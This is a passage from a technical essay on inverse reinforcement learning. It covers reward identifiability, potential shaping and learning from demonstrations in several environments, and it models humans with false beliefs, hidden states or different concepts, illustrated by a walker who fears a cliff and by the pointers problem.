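
If the dynamics change, pure potential shaping is still harmless as long as the reward is recorded for each transition, as $r(s, a, s')$, because someone gets the bonus for the bench only by reaching it. But an observer who infers $r(s, a)$ attaches the bonus to the action that used to lead to the bench, even if it no longer does.

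Suppose the city builds a short cut, so that the step that used to end at the bench now leads straight past it. The detour now takes 6 steps instead of 7, and its true value is $10 - 6 = 4$, still less than the edge path's 7. The shaped reward still includes the bonus of 5 for that step but no longer subtracts 5 for leaving the bench, so the detour's total is $4 + 5 = 9$. An assistant that uses the shaped reward therefore sends the walker on the detour, whose true value is 3 less than the edge path's.

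Redistribution fails in a similar way. If the city drains the puddle on the original detour, the redistributed reward raises that route from 3 to 8, although the walker never minded the puddle. If the edge becomes slippery, with a 10 per cent chance of a fall on the last step, the edge path has an expected reward of $0.9 \times 7 - 0.1 \times 100 = -3.7$ or $0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 1000 = 106.3$, depending on whether the agent happened to select a total of $-100$ or $1000$ for a fall.

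Economists know a version of this problem from Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy. Cao and colleagues cite him to explain why a reward that merely reproduces past behaviour isn't enough for forecasting.

### Narrowing the choice within one environment

Economists usually supply the missing $n$ numbers by assumption. For each state, they fix the reward of one action, called the anchor action, and Kang shows that this determines all the other rewards. In Kang's example, a decision about when to replace a bus engine, the anchor action is replacement, whose cost the researcher treats as known. Kang describes the assumption as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is right for the observed environment, but if the assumed numbers are wrong, the inferred reward differs from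 the true reward by some potential and can fail under new dynamics, as the walker's shaped reward did.

Less skilled demonstrators provide evidence about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) considers an observer who watches one perfect demonstrator and several worse ones, as a racing team might watch professionals, test drivers and juniors. The observer knows an upper limit on how much value each worse demonstrator loses compared with the perfect one.

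A perfect walker who takes the edge path shows only that the penalty $c$ for a step is at least 0. If a second walker takes the detour, and the observer knows that this walker loses at most 6, then $4c \le 6$, so $c$ is at most 1.5. The second walker adds no information if they also take the edge path, or if the limit on their loss is too loose to rule out any remaining value of $c$.

Poiani and colleagues prove that this evidence restricts only how bad the actions that the perfect demonstrator avoids can be. It restricts the potential no further, so the method helps little with transfer to new dynamics. The limit is also hard to obtain because it must be in units of the reward the observer is trying to learn.

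An agent can also accept the ambiguity and look for a policy that does tolerably well under every compatible reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{r \,\in\, \mathcal{R}} \left[ V^{*}_{r} - V^{\pi}_{r} \right],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of compatible rewards and both values refer to the environment in which the agent will act. Say that the potential of the bench may lie anywhere between −5 and 5. Once the short cut opens, the detour is worth between −1 and 9, while the edge path is worth 7. Taking the edge path costs at most 2 and taking the detour costs at most 8, so a cautious agent takes the edge path. If it may randomise, taking the edge path 80 per cent of the time lowers the worst expected loss to 1.6.

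The guarantee holds only if $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm also solves a narrower problem, estimating how much better one given policy is than another. In their small simulated example, the true difference was 0.39. Six pieces of feedback left every value from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, and the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. An arbitrary compatible reward would have had a worst-case error of 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy was better.

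### Demonstrations in two environments

Watching the same person, or people with the same reward function, under different dynamics can supply the missing information about $V$. Before the short cut opens, the plain and the shaped reward both predict that the walker takes the edge path 98 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the plain reward predicts 95 per cent and the shaped reward 12 per cent, so a few more walks are usually enough to tell the two rewards apart.

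For the general case, write the reward in terms of the policy and the soft value once for each environment, and set the two expressions equal:

$$V_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} T_1(s' \mid s, a) V_1(s') - V_2(s) + \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} T_2(s' \mid s, a) V_2(s') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}.$$

This gives one linear equation for each state and action, with $2n$ unknown soft values. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the behaviour, so at best the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that the equations achieve this if the environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the requirement in terms of shaping. Identification fails if a potential in one environment and a potential in the other can turn the true reward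 into the same alternative reward.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this requirement into a test that a computer can run. With $n$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank $2n - 1$, that is, when $2n - 1$ of the equations are independent. In 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid of 100 squares, changing the share of random movement from 40 to 20 per cent was enough to identify the reward, and so was changing only the discount factor. Small errors in the estimated dynamics can change the rank, so the paper also gives a stricter version of the test that allows for a known margin of error.

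Observing a person in any number of environments cannot fully identify their reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of what they do. A walker may love sunshine, but no route brings more of it, so the preference never affects a choice and an agent can often act correctly without knowing it. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid with wind, where the reward was never identifiable. After demonstrations under four different wind patterns, every compatible reward still led to the right policy under any other pattern. The condition for this transfer is that demonstrations in the new environment would not rule out any more rewards.

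Knowing the form of the reward also helps to identify it. In a simulated model of a firm's investments, productivity varied independently of the firm's decisions, and behaviour in two environments was not enough to identify the reward. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, remaining capital and new investment), the same two environments were enough to identify it exactly.

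### Choosing the environments

Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it helps to collect them where they reveal most about the reward. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the agent choose the dynamics for each demonstration from a finite list. The agent first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly each possible change to the reward would alter the demonstrator's behaviour under each set of dynamics, and picks the dynamics that reveal most about the parts of the reward it knows least about.

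They prove that after the warm-up, the largest loss on any listed dynamics shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. Under unlisted dynamics, an extra error may remain however many demonstrations are added. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, with a known $\beta$, under every set of dynamics the agent may choose.

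In a test with 100 random mazes and simulated demonstrators, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. This version of active choice had no warm-up, and the proof does not cover it. The version with the warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Active choice had no advantage in another test where all the dynamics gave the same information about the reward.

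The program often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A simulated demonstrator's model of the maze includes the walls, so it moves at random, which shows that its reward is the same for every square it can reach. A person who had not noticed the walls would head for a goal, and the agent would wrongly infer that the person liked the squares along the way.

### A demonstrator who understands both environments

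The same difficulty affects every result that combines environments, because the equations use $T_1$ and $T_2$ on the assumption that the demonstrator knows the dynamics of each environment. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person in a changing environment could replace two demonstrators if that person adapts to the changes. But people often learn of a change late, and their beliefs are most likely to be wrong in a new environment.

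Suppose that the walker hasn't heard about the short cut. The walker still values the detour at 3 and takes the edge path 98 per cent of the time, not 95. An agent that assumes the walker knows about the short cut must explain why the detour seems to be worth 3 instead of 4. If the potential of the bench is the only unknown, the only solution is −1. The agent concludes that the walker dislikes reaching the bench, but the walker doesn't care about benches and is only unaware of the short cut.

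## How a difference between the two models is represented

The agent misinterprets the walk because it assumes that the walker also knows about the short cut. To interpret the walk correctly, it needs a formula for the choices of someone whose model of the environment differs from its own. The right formula depends on how the two models differ. The walker may be wrong about where actions lead, may not know the current situation, or may group situations using concepts that the agent doesn't have.

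### False beliefs about where actions lead

If the disagreement concerns the dynamics, the agent can keep the soft Bellman equations and put the human's model in place of the true dynamics:

$$Q_H(s, a) = \sum_{s'} T_H(s' \mid s, a)\left[r(s, a, s') + \gamma\, V_H(s')\right].$$

The agent computes $V_H$ from $Q_H$ as before, and the choice probabilities $\pi_H(a \mid s)$ are again proportional to $\exp(\beta\, Q_H(s, a))$. This describes a person who plans sensibly with a false model. But the real world decides what happens after each choice, so the probability of a whole record of states and actions is

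$$\prod_t \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

In Rust's version, both factors use the same dynamics. Here the first factor depends on $T_H$ and the second on $T$. The second factor contains neither the reward nor $T_H$, so it cancels when the agent compares two explanations of the same behaviour.

The walker who fears the cliff almost always takes the detour. If this walker takes the edge path, the last step leads safely to the goal, whatever the walker expected.

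For this reason, the agent can't find $T_H$ by the usual method of fitting a model to recorded next states. Reddy and colleagues explain that those states show what happened, and only the actions give indirect evidence of what the person thought would happen. $T_H$ can also have many more parameters than the reward. On the grid of 100 squares, the reward has 400 parameters, but if the person might believe anything about the dynamics, $T_H$ has $400 \times 99 = 39{,}600$ free parameters.

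Reddy and colleagues assume that $T_H$ stays the same, which they consider reasonable for somebody who has practised steering a robot and still finds it unintuitive. But a beginner's model changes from one attempt to the next. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* makes assumptions about beginners' results instead of their beliefs. One version assumes that the person's average shortfall relative to the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. Another assumes that the person's choices approach those of an optimal Boltzmann-rational person. Under these assumptions, the paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and shows that other guarantees are impossible.

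People can also have false beliefs about a machine they are judging. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, warn that an agent can then misread their feedback and so mistake what they want. For example, someone who thinks a robot can turn on the spot may mark it down for a wide turn that was the tightest it could make.

A false belief differs from a real change of environment, although the two can produce the same actions. Suppose the walker gives demonstrations on a rainy day, when the last step of the edge path actually carries a 10 per cent risk of a fall. The agent will act on a dry day. The walker knows about the risk and takes the detour 99.9 per cent of the time, as the frightened walker does on a dry day. In the rainy-day case, however, the rainy-day dynamics belong in both factors of the formula.

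The agent can learn the rainy-day dynamics by observing crossings, because one in ten ends in a fall. On the dry day, the agent could observe any number of safe crossings without learning that the walker expects to fall. The right assistance also differs, because the detour is the better route in the rain, while on a dry day the frightened walker could gain 4 by switching to the edge path.

### Missing knowledge of the current state

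A person can fully understand how actions work and still not know what state the world is in. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who travels to a café that has already closed. An agent that assumes the person knew it was closed has to attribute the trip to another motive, such as a fondness for walking.

The usual model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process. Divide the state into a part $x$ that the person can see, such as their own location, and a hidden part $y$, such as whether the café is open. The person has a belief $b(y)$, which assigns a probability to each possible value of $y$. After an observation $o_t$, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief:

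$$b_t(y) \;\propto\; P(o_t \mid x_t, y)\; b_{t-1}(y).$$

The person then chooses according to this belief:

$$P(a_t \mid b_t, x_t) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\, Q(b_t, x_t, a_t)\right).$$

The Q-value averages the reward over everything the person thinks possible and accounts for what they expect to find out later. Suppose a drink at the café has a reward of 10 and the trip there has a reward of $-3$. If someone thinks the café is open with probability 0.9, their Q-value for going is $0.9 \times 10 - 3 = 6$, and with $\beta = 1$ they set out 99.8 per cent of the time. Someone with the same tastes who knows the café is closed has a Q-value of $-3$ for going and sets out 4.7 per cent of the time.

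The agent calculates the probability of a sequence of actions by multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions. It has to estimate both the person's reward and their initial belief. If the agent knows what the person could see while acting, it can work out their later beliefs from the initial one.

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) used this model to study how people explain each other's behaviour. They begin with Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have needed the book badly enough to try even though he was almost certain the library was closed. If he was already carrying a book due the next day, he may have known it was closed and come to use the drop box. The agent needs a joint probability for each combination of belief and desire, because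 a stronger desire can make up for a weaker belief that the library is open.

Their experiment used animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, so at least one is always missing. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck at the start, but a building hides the other spot. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then goes back and eats at the Korean one.

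The student evidently prefers Korean food to Lebanese. Since each step takes a little effort, the student must also have hoped to find something better than Korean food behind the building. The best explanation is that the student likes the Mexican truck most, although it never appears.

The researchers asked people to rate how much each student liked each truck, and what the student had initially expected to find in the hidden spot. They then compared the average ratings with the predictions of their model and of two simpler ones. The correlations were:

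| Model of the student | Ratings of desires | Ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Has beliefs and updates them | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Knows where every truck is | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Has beliefs but never updates them | 0.61 | 0.39 |

People seem to interpret behaviour in terms of beliefs that change with what a person sees. The evidence comes from 16 participants, and the researchers left out ratings made halfway through an animation because many participants found those trials confusing. Most of the model's largest errors occurred when a student took a route that made no sense under any combination of beliefs and desires.

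Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs were harder to predict than desires because actions show them less directly. Reaching for a glass shows that somebody wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what they believe is in the glass. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a later model that also infers what the person has perceived.

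### False beliefs combined with temptation

People can make apparently bad choices for reasons other than ignorance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) combined uncertain beliefs with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. With $k = 1$, a person prefers \$100 now to \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's \$110 is worth only \$55 to them now. The same person prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but will switch to the \$100 when day 30 arrives.

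A sophisticated person foresees such reversals and plans around them, while a naive person doesn't. Naivety is also a false belief, though it concerns the person's own future choices. The agent searches over initial beliefs $b_0$, rewards $r$, discount rates $k$, noise levels $\beta$ and types of person $Y$, where $Y$ records whether the person discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether they are naive or sophisticated:

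$$P(b_0, r, k, \beta, Y \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid b_0, r, k, \beta, Y)\; P(b_0, r, k, \beta, Y).$$

In one of their examples, somebody takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The short route passes a doughnut shop, so the person may be avoiding temptation. The long route passes a noodle shop that is closed, so the person may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The route is good evidence that the person likes noodles if they were confident the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if they knew it was closed.

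Evans and colleagues checked whether people reason in the same way. When 120 participants knew that the person in the animation had accurate beliefs and usually preferred the café, they gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. In another experiment, 71 participants knew neither fact and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common kinds of explanation matched the model's top three.

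In the last experiment, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, because the long route looked like a deliberate effort to avoid doughnuts. Of the 50 participants, 54 per cent agreed, but the margin of error was 7 points, so they may have been evenly divided. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts.

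These experiments compare the program with other observers, who may be wrong about what somebody wants. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard. The belief model also assumes that people remember everything they have seen. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who keeps forgetting their passwords, and warn that an agent might conclude this person enjoys resetting them.

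### Treating an unknown rule as a hidden state

A false belief about the dynamics can take the same mathematical form as a false belief about the current state. Let $\omega$ label a possible rule for how the environment works, with dynamics $T_\omega$, and add this label to the state. The rule never changes, so the enlarged environment has dynamics

$$\bar{T}(s', \omega' \mid s, \omega, a) = \begin{cases} T_{\omega}(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } \omega' = \omega, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

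The person sees $s$ but not $\omega$, and has a belief $b(\omega)$. If the person is certain of one rule, with dynamics $T_H$, the formula for hidden states gives exactly the Q-values $Q_H$ from before. The food trucks fit this pattern because their locations are hidden and stay fixed throughout the student's walk.

The hidden-state form can also describe doubt about a rule. One walker may be certain that anyone who takes the last step of the edge path has a 10 per cent chance of slipping. Another may think there is a 10 per cent chance that the rock there is permanently loose and everyone slips, and that otherwise it is firm and nobody does. On a single walk, both value the edge path at $-3.7$ and behave identically.

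The two walkers respond differently to experience. After one safe crossing, the walker who was unsure about the rock knows that it is firm and values the edge path at 7. The walker who was certain of a random risk attributes the safe crossing to luck and still values the path at $-3.7$, because Bayes' theorem can't change a belief held with certainty.

They may even act differently before either has crossed. Suppose each plans three walks, and that a fall, though costly, leaves the walker able to take the detour next time. Three detours are worth 9. For the walker who wonders about the rock, testing the edge on the first walk is worth

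$$-3.7 + 2 \times (0.9 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 3) = 9.5,$$

because the result shows which route to take on the other two walks. The walker who is certain of a random risk has nothing to learn and does best to take the detour every time. No single fixed $T_H$ over the original states can represent the walker who wants to find out, unless the state also includes the walker's changing belief.

This makes hidden states the more general form, but the agent then has to list the rules the person considers possible. A fixed $T_H$ is often suitable for someone whose beliefs have settled, and a belief over rules for someone who is still learning.

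### Different concepts

People may also fail to use a distinction that the agent makes. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane without knowing that it is one. An observer who assumes the person has the concept might infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

Rane and colleagues build on a theory that people simplify problems to save attention, and call each simplified version of a problem a construal. Their formula gives a joint probability to the reward and the simplified dynamics, which take the place of $T_H$:

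$$P(r, T_H \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r, T_H) \prod_t \pi_H(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The simplified dynamics apply to the same states as the true dynamics, so the formula is the same as the one for false dynamics. The human's psychology affects the prior, $P(r, T_H)$, which can assign higher probability to models that leave out details than to models that are wrong in arbitrary ways.

They also give a limit on the harm that an agent can do by ignoring construals. Let $\hat{\pi}_H$ be the policy the agent learns when it allows for the construal, and $\hat{\pi}_T$ the policy it learns when it assumes the person used the true dynamics. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the true values of the two policies satisfy

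$$\left|V^{\hat{\pi}_H} - V^{\hat{\pi}_T}\right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \left|T(s' \mid s, a) - T_H(s' \mid s, a)\right|.$$

Rane and colleagues conclude from this bound that the risk grows quickly with the mismatch, but an upper bound can be large even when the actual harm is small. This one is often too loose to be useful. If a person thinks a door is locked when it is open, the sum on the right equals 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is then 180, although the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20.

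Their simulation is better evidence of harm. It used mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and blue blocks. Some blocks had light blue notches that anyone could walk through, but some simulated demonstrators treated the whole block as solid. In the hardest case, one of these demonstrators preferred the pink goal but saw a way to reach it in only one of the three mazes, so it went to the yellow goal in the other two. A standard program confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while a program that considered both construals of the notches, as passable or as solid, correctly inferred a preference for pink.

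The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked whether each demonstrator understood the notches and preferred the pink goal. In the hardest case, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three cases. Across all four, their answers correlated at 0.97 with the program that considered construals and at 0.76 with the standard one.

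The correlation is based on only four cases. The researchers had also told participants that people always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that some might not notice the notches. The experiment therefore shows that most people can use this explanation when somebody suggests it, but not how often they would think of it themselves. The researchers also built into the program the assumption that the notches were the only feature a demonstrator might miss, though they acknowledge that real situations contain countless such features.

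The maze formula assumes that the person and the agent have the same list of states. To represent a coarser set of concepts, let $\varphi(s)$ be the concept under which the person places the agent's state $s$. The person's reward and dynamics now apply to concepts, and the choice probabilities are

$$P(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\beta\, Q_H(\varphi(s), a)\right).$$

A person who thinks of both the bike lane and the pavement as "the side of the road" must choose each action as often in one as in the other, and an observer can check whether they do.

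If the agent knows $\varphi$, it can rewrite this case in terms of its own states. It gives every state the reward of its concept and divides the probability of each next concept evenly among that concept's states:

$$\tilde{T}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{T_H(\varphi(s') \mid \varphi(s), a)}{\text{number of states in } \varphi(s')}.$$

All states within a concept then have the same value, and the predicted choices don't change. The missing concept can therefore be represented as a false belief about the dynamics, and the agent can turn that belief into a hidden state by adding the rule to the state, as before. Finding $\varphi$ is the difficult part, since even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

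The rewriting also helps the agent act on the person's behalf. Somebody who doesn't know about bike lanes still has the concept of being hit by a bicycle and doesn't want that to happen. The agent can keep this preference, replace the dynamics the person assumes with the true ones, and advise the person to step onto the pavement.

### Values that refer to the person's own model

The rewriting fails when a person cares about something that is not a function of the agent's state. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely thinking that they are. An agent whose model contains no ghosts can't tell what would fulfil this wish.

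Wentworth argues that the difficulty is general, because people's values are mostly about latent variables, which people infer and never observe directly. For example, a smile is only evidence of another person's happiness, and someone may care about the happiness of people they will never meet. Trees and cars are also latent variables in this sense, since the eye receives only light.

When a latent variable corresponds to something real, the agent should use its true value, not the person's estimate. But the agent first has to find out what the variable corresponds to in its own model, if anything, and what would count as a correspondence. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. The agent can't simply adopt the person's model, because that model may make bad predictions, but the agent's own model may lack the things the person values. Wentworth expects some cases to be manageable. For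 example, even an alien with a very different model could recognise trees, because examining one tree helps to predict what others are like.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a similar problem within a single machine. If a machine's goal refers to objects in its model of the world, and the machine replaces this model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

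A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, accepts the objection that the agent can ignore ghosts if there are none, but only when the person's beliefs already settle what they would want in a world without ghosts. Some people may base their honesty, their diligence and their duties to their family on what their ancestors' ghosts would want. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep all these values, drop them all, or keep only some. They might not trust their own first reaction, so even an accurate prediction of it would not settle what the agent should do.

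The post also discusses depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, although many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An agent that models those problems in detail might have no variable for depression itself. The agent shouldn't aim to convince people that their depression is cured, and using the cruder human model would waste what it knows. Wentworth suggests looking for a translation between the two models, but a good one may not exist. The post instead proposes that the agent use models that people would trust to track what they care about, much as a patient may trust a psychiatrist to judge their depression better than they can.

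Someone's concepts may also work only in familiar conditions. *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known* describes a person who twice tells an AI system that what they really want is money. The person would presumably answer differently if asked about a world in which money could buy nothing and everyone despised them. If nobody has asked about such a world, there may not yet be a definite reward for the agent to find.

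*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others (2026)*, a preprint, concludes that machines and people should align their representations of states before aligning their values. It argues that learning from human feedback works where the two already happen to share a representation. This order makes sense for concepts like ghosts and depression, where the agent doesn't yet know what the reward is about. But in the maze, the program inferred the construal and the reward together.

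Whether different concepts can be rewritten as hidden states therefore depends on whether the agent needs to predict the person's behaviour or help them. To predict the behaviour of someone who believes in ghosts, it can add an imaginary variable $g$ for the ghosts' happiness and give the person a belief about it. This may correctly predict that the person will keep a promise to please an ancestor. To help the student find lunch, an agent could replace the student's belief with the trucks' real locations. It can't do the same for the belief about ghosts, because there is no real value of $g$ to use.

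The table lists the formula for each kind of difference and what the agent has to estimate besides the reward and $\beta$.

| What differs | The probability of action $a$ is proportional to | What the agent must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about where actions lead | $\exp(\beta\, Q_H(s, a))$ | The human's model, $T_H$ |
| Knowledge of the current state | $\exp(\beta\, Q(b_t, x_t, a))$ | The initial belief $b_0$, and what the person could see |
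| Concepts that group the agent's states | $\exp(\beta\, Q_H(\varphi(s), a))$ | The grouping $\varphi$, and $T_H$ over concepts |
| Concepts missing from the agent's model | $\exp(\beta\, Q(b_t, s_t, a))$, with $b_t$ a belief about an added variable $g$ | The initial belief about $g$, and what $g$ corresponds to, if anything |

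## What the agent learns when it assumes a shared model

Each formula in the table requires the agent to estimate something about the person's model. Most agents skip this step and interpret every choice using their own dynamics. They can't detect the mistake from the data, because if the person is soft-optimal and has false beliefs about where actions lead, some reward function always reproduces the person's choices exactly under the agent's dynamics.

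### How a false belief turns into a reward

Suppose the person has the reward function $r(s, a)$ and plans with $T_H$, so that

$$Q_H(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_H(s' \mid s, a)\, V_H(s').$$

The agent sees the resulting policy and looks for a reward $\hat{r}$ that would have produced it if the person had planned with $T$. One way to find it is to leave $Q_H$ and $V_H$ as they are, and work out which immediate reward would make them correct under $T$:

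$$\hat{r}(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V_H(s').$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$\hat{r}(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[T_H(s' \mid s, a) - T(s' \mid s, a)\big]\, V_H(s').$$

To check the result, put $\hat{r}$ and $T$ into the soft Bellman equations. The terms containing $T$ cancel, and $Q_H$ and $V_H$ solve the equations. There is only one solution, so the predicted policy is exactly the person's own. By the identification theorem, the other rewards $r(s, a)$ that fit are those that differ from $\hat{r}$ by potential shaping under $T$. (If the true reward depends on the next state, $r(s, a)$ stands for its average under $T_H$.)

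The added term is a spurious bonus or penalty. It compares the outcomes the person expects from an action with those the agent expects, valuing both by the person's standards. It is positive when the person is more optimistic than the agent, negative when the person is more pessimistic, and zero when the two models agree about the action. The comparison is the same whichever model is wrong. In Nottingham and Spokane, the drivers were right and the map was wrong, and the rewards Google's program gave to the gate and the posts have the signs the formula predicts.

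The spurious bonus or penalty is at most $\gamma\delta$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values of $V_H$ among the possible next states. Here $\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s'} |T_H(s' \mid s, a) - T(s' \mid s, a)|$ is the misplaced probability, the share of probability that $T_H$ assigns to the wrong next states. A small false belief can therefore produce a large spurious reward if the person thinks some of the possible next states are much better than others.

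### The walker who fears the cliff

The frightened walker wrongly believes that the last step of the edge path carries a 10 per cent chance of falling. Suppose that reaching the goal is worth 10 and falling is worth −97, so that a path ending in a fall totals −100 after subtracting 3 for its three steps. The walker expects the last step to lead to an outcome worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 97 = -0.7$, while the agent knows that it leads to the goal, worth 10. The spurious penalty is the difference, 10.7.

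The walker values the edge path at −3.7 and the detour at 3, so with $\beta = 1$ the probability of taking the edge path is $e^{-3.7}/(e^{-3.7} + e^{3})$, about 0.0012. An agent that knew the rewards for the goal and the steps, and knew the edge to be safe, would expect a probability of 0.982. To explain the gap, it concludes that the walker attaches a penalty of 10.7 to the edge path, more than the reward for reaching the goal. A bonus of 10.7 for the detour would explain the gap equally well, since only the difference in value between the two routes affects the choice.

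More data make the agent more confident in the wrong reward. The Bayesian agent gives the cliff-averse reward a probability of 98 per cent after one detour and 99.96 per cent after two, although the walker is not averse to cliffs and only has a false belief about this one.

If the agent then chooses a route for the walker, it compares −3.7 with 3 and takes the detour. The walker receives 3 instead of 7, a loss of 4. The table shows how this loss depends on the walker's belief about the risk.

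| Believed risk of a fall | How often the walker takes the edge path | Penalty the agent infers | Loss when the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 1.07 | 0 |
| 5% | 20.6% | 5.35 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.12% | 10.7 | 4 |

The loss appears suddenly when the believed risk reaches about 3.7 per cent, because the spurious penalty then cancels the edge path's real advantage of 4. Below that point, the inferred reward is wrong but harmless, at least for this choice. With higher stakes, a much smaller error is enough. If the walker thought a fall would leave a total payoff of −10,000, a believed risk of 0.1 per cent would produce a penalty of 10.

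An agent that is soft-optimal for the spurious reward $\hat{r}$ under $T$ behaves exactly as the person does, mistakes included, however accurate $T$ is. The agent therefore loses the advantage of having a better model than the person's, which should have let it help by planning better.

The agent can do worse than the person once beliefs change. Suppose a guide convinces the walker that the edge is safe. The walker now takes the edge path 98 per cent of the time, but an agent that has stored a dislike of 10.7 still chooses the detour. If a flood makes the detour longer, the agent will accept a route up to 10.7 worse than the edge path to avoid a danger the walker no longer believes in.

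Checking the agent's predictions against further walks would not have exposed the error. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a misspecified model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the person's values, because accurate predictions of observed actions are weak evidence about the unobserved quantities behind them. Here the predictions are perfect until the guide's visit changes the walker's belief, and they fail then, when the difference between a fear and a dislike starts to matter.

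### A definition of robustness

The walker is one case. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general definition of when an agent can tolerate a wrong assumption. Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the agent assumes, written as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and let $g$ be the rule that really produced the behaviour. If the true reward is $r$, the agent observes the policy $g(r)$ and settles on some $\hat{r}$ with $f(\hat{r}) = g(r)$. Then $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

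- whenever $f(r_1) = g(r_2)$, the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equivalent;
- whenever $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$, they are also equivalent, so the agent would have succeeded if its assumption had been right;
- $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces, so the agent never meets behaviour it considers impossible;
- $f$ and $g$ differ for at least one reward.

Two rewards count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in a given environment or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. A person with a false model fits this scheme. For example, $f$ and $g$ can both be Boltzmann rationality, with $f$ using $T$ and $g$ using $T_H$.

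This definition treats a slightly wrong reward the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore require two rewards to be within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other instead of equivalent. To measure this distance, they first remove differences due only to potential shaping or next-state redistribution by replacing each reward with the smallest reward function that those operations can produce from it. They then scale both results to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The final distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated, as most pairs are.

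Of the walker's two routes, the edge path scores higher under the true reward and the detour scores higher under the inferred reward. The two rewards rank all mixtures of the routes in opposite orders, so the distance between the rewards is 1. With a believed risk of 1 per cent, the distance would be 0.

### Why a nearly correct model gives no guarantee

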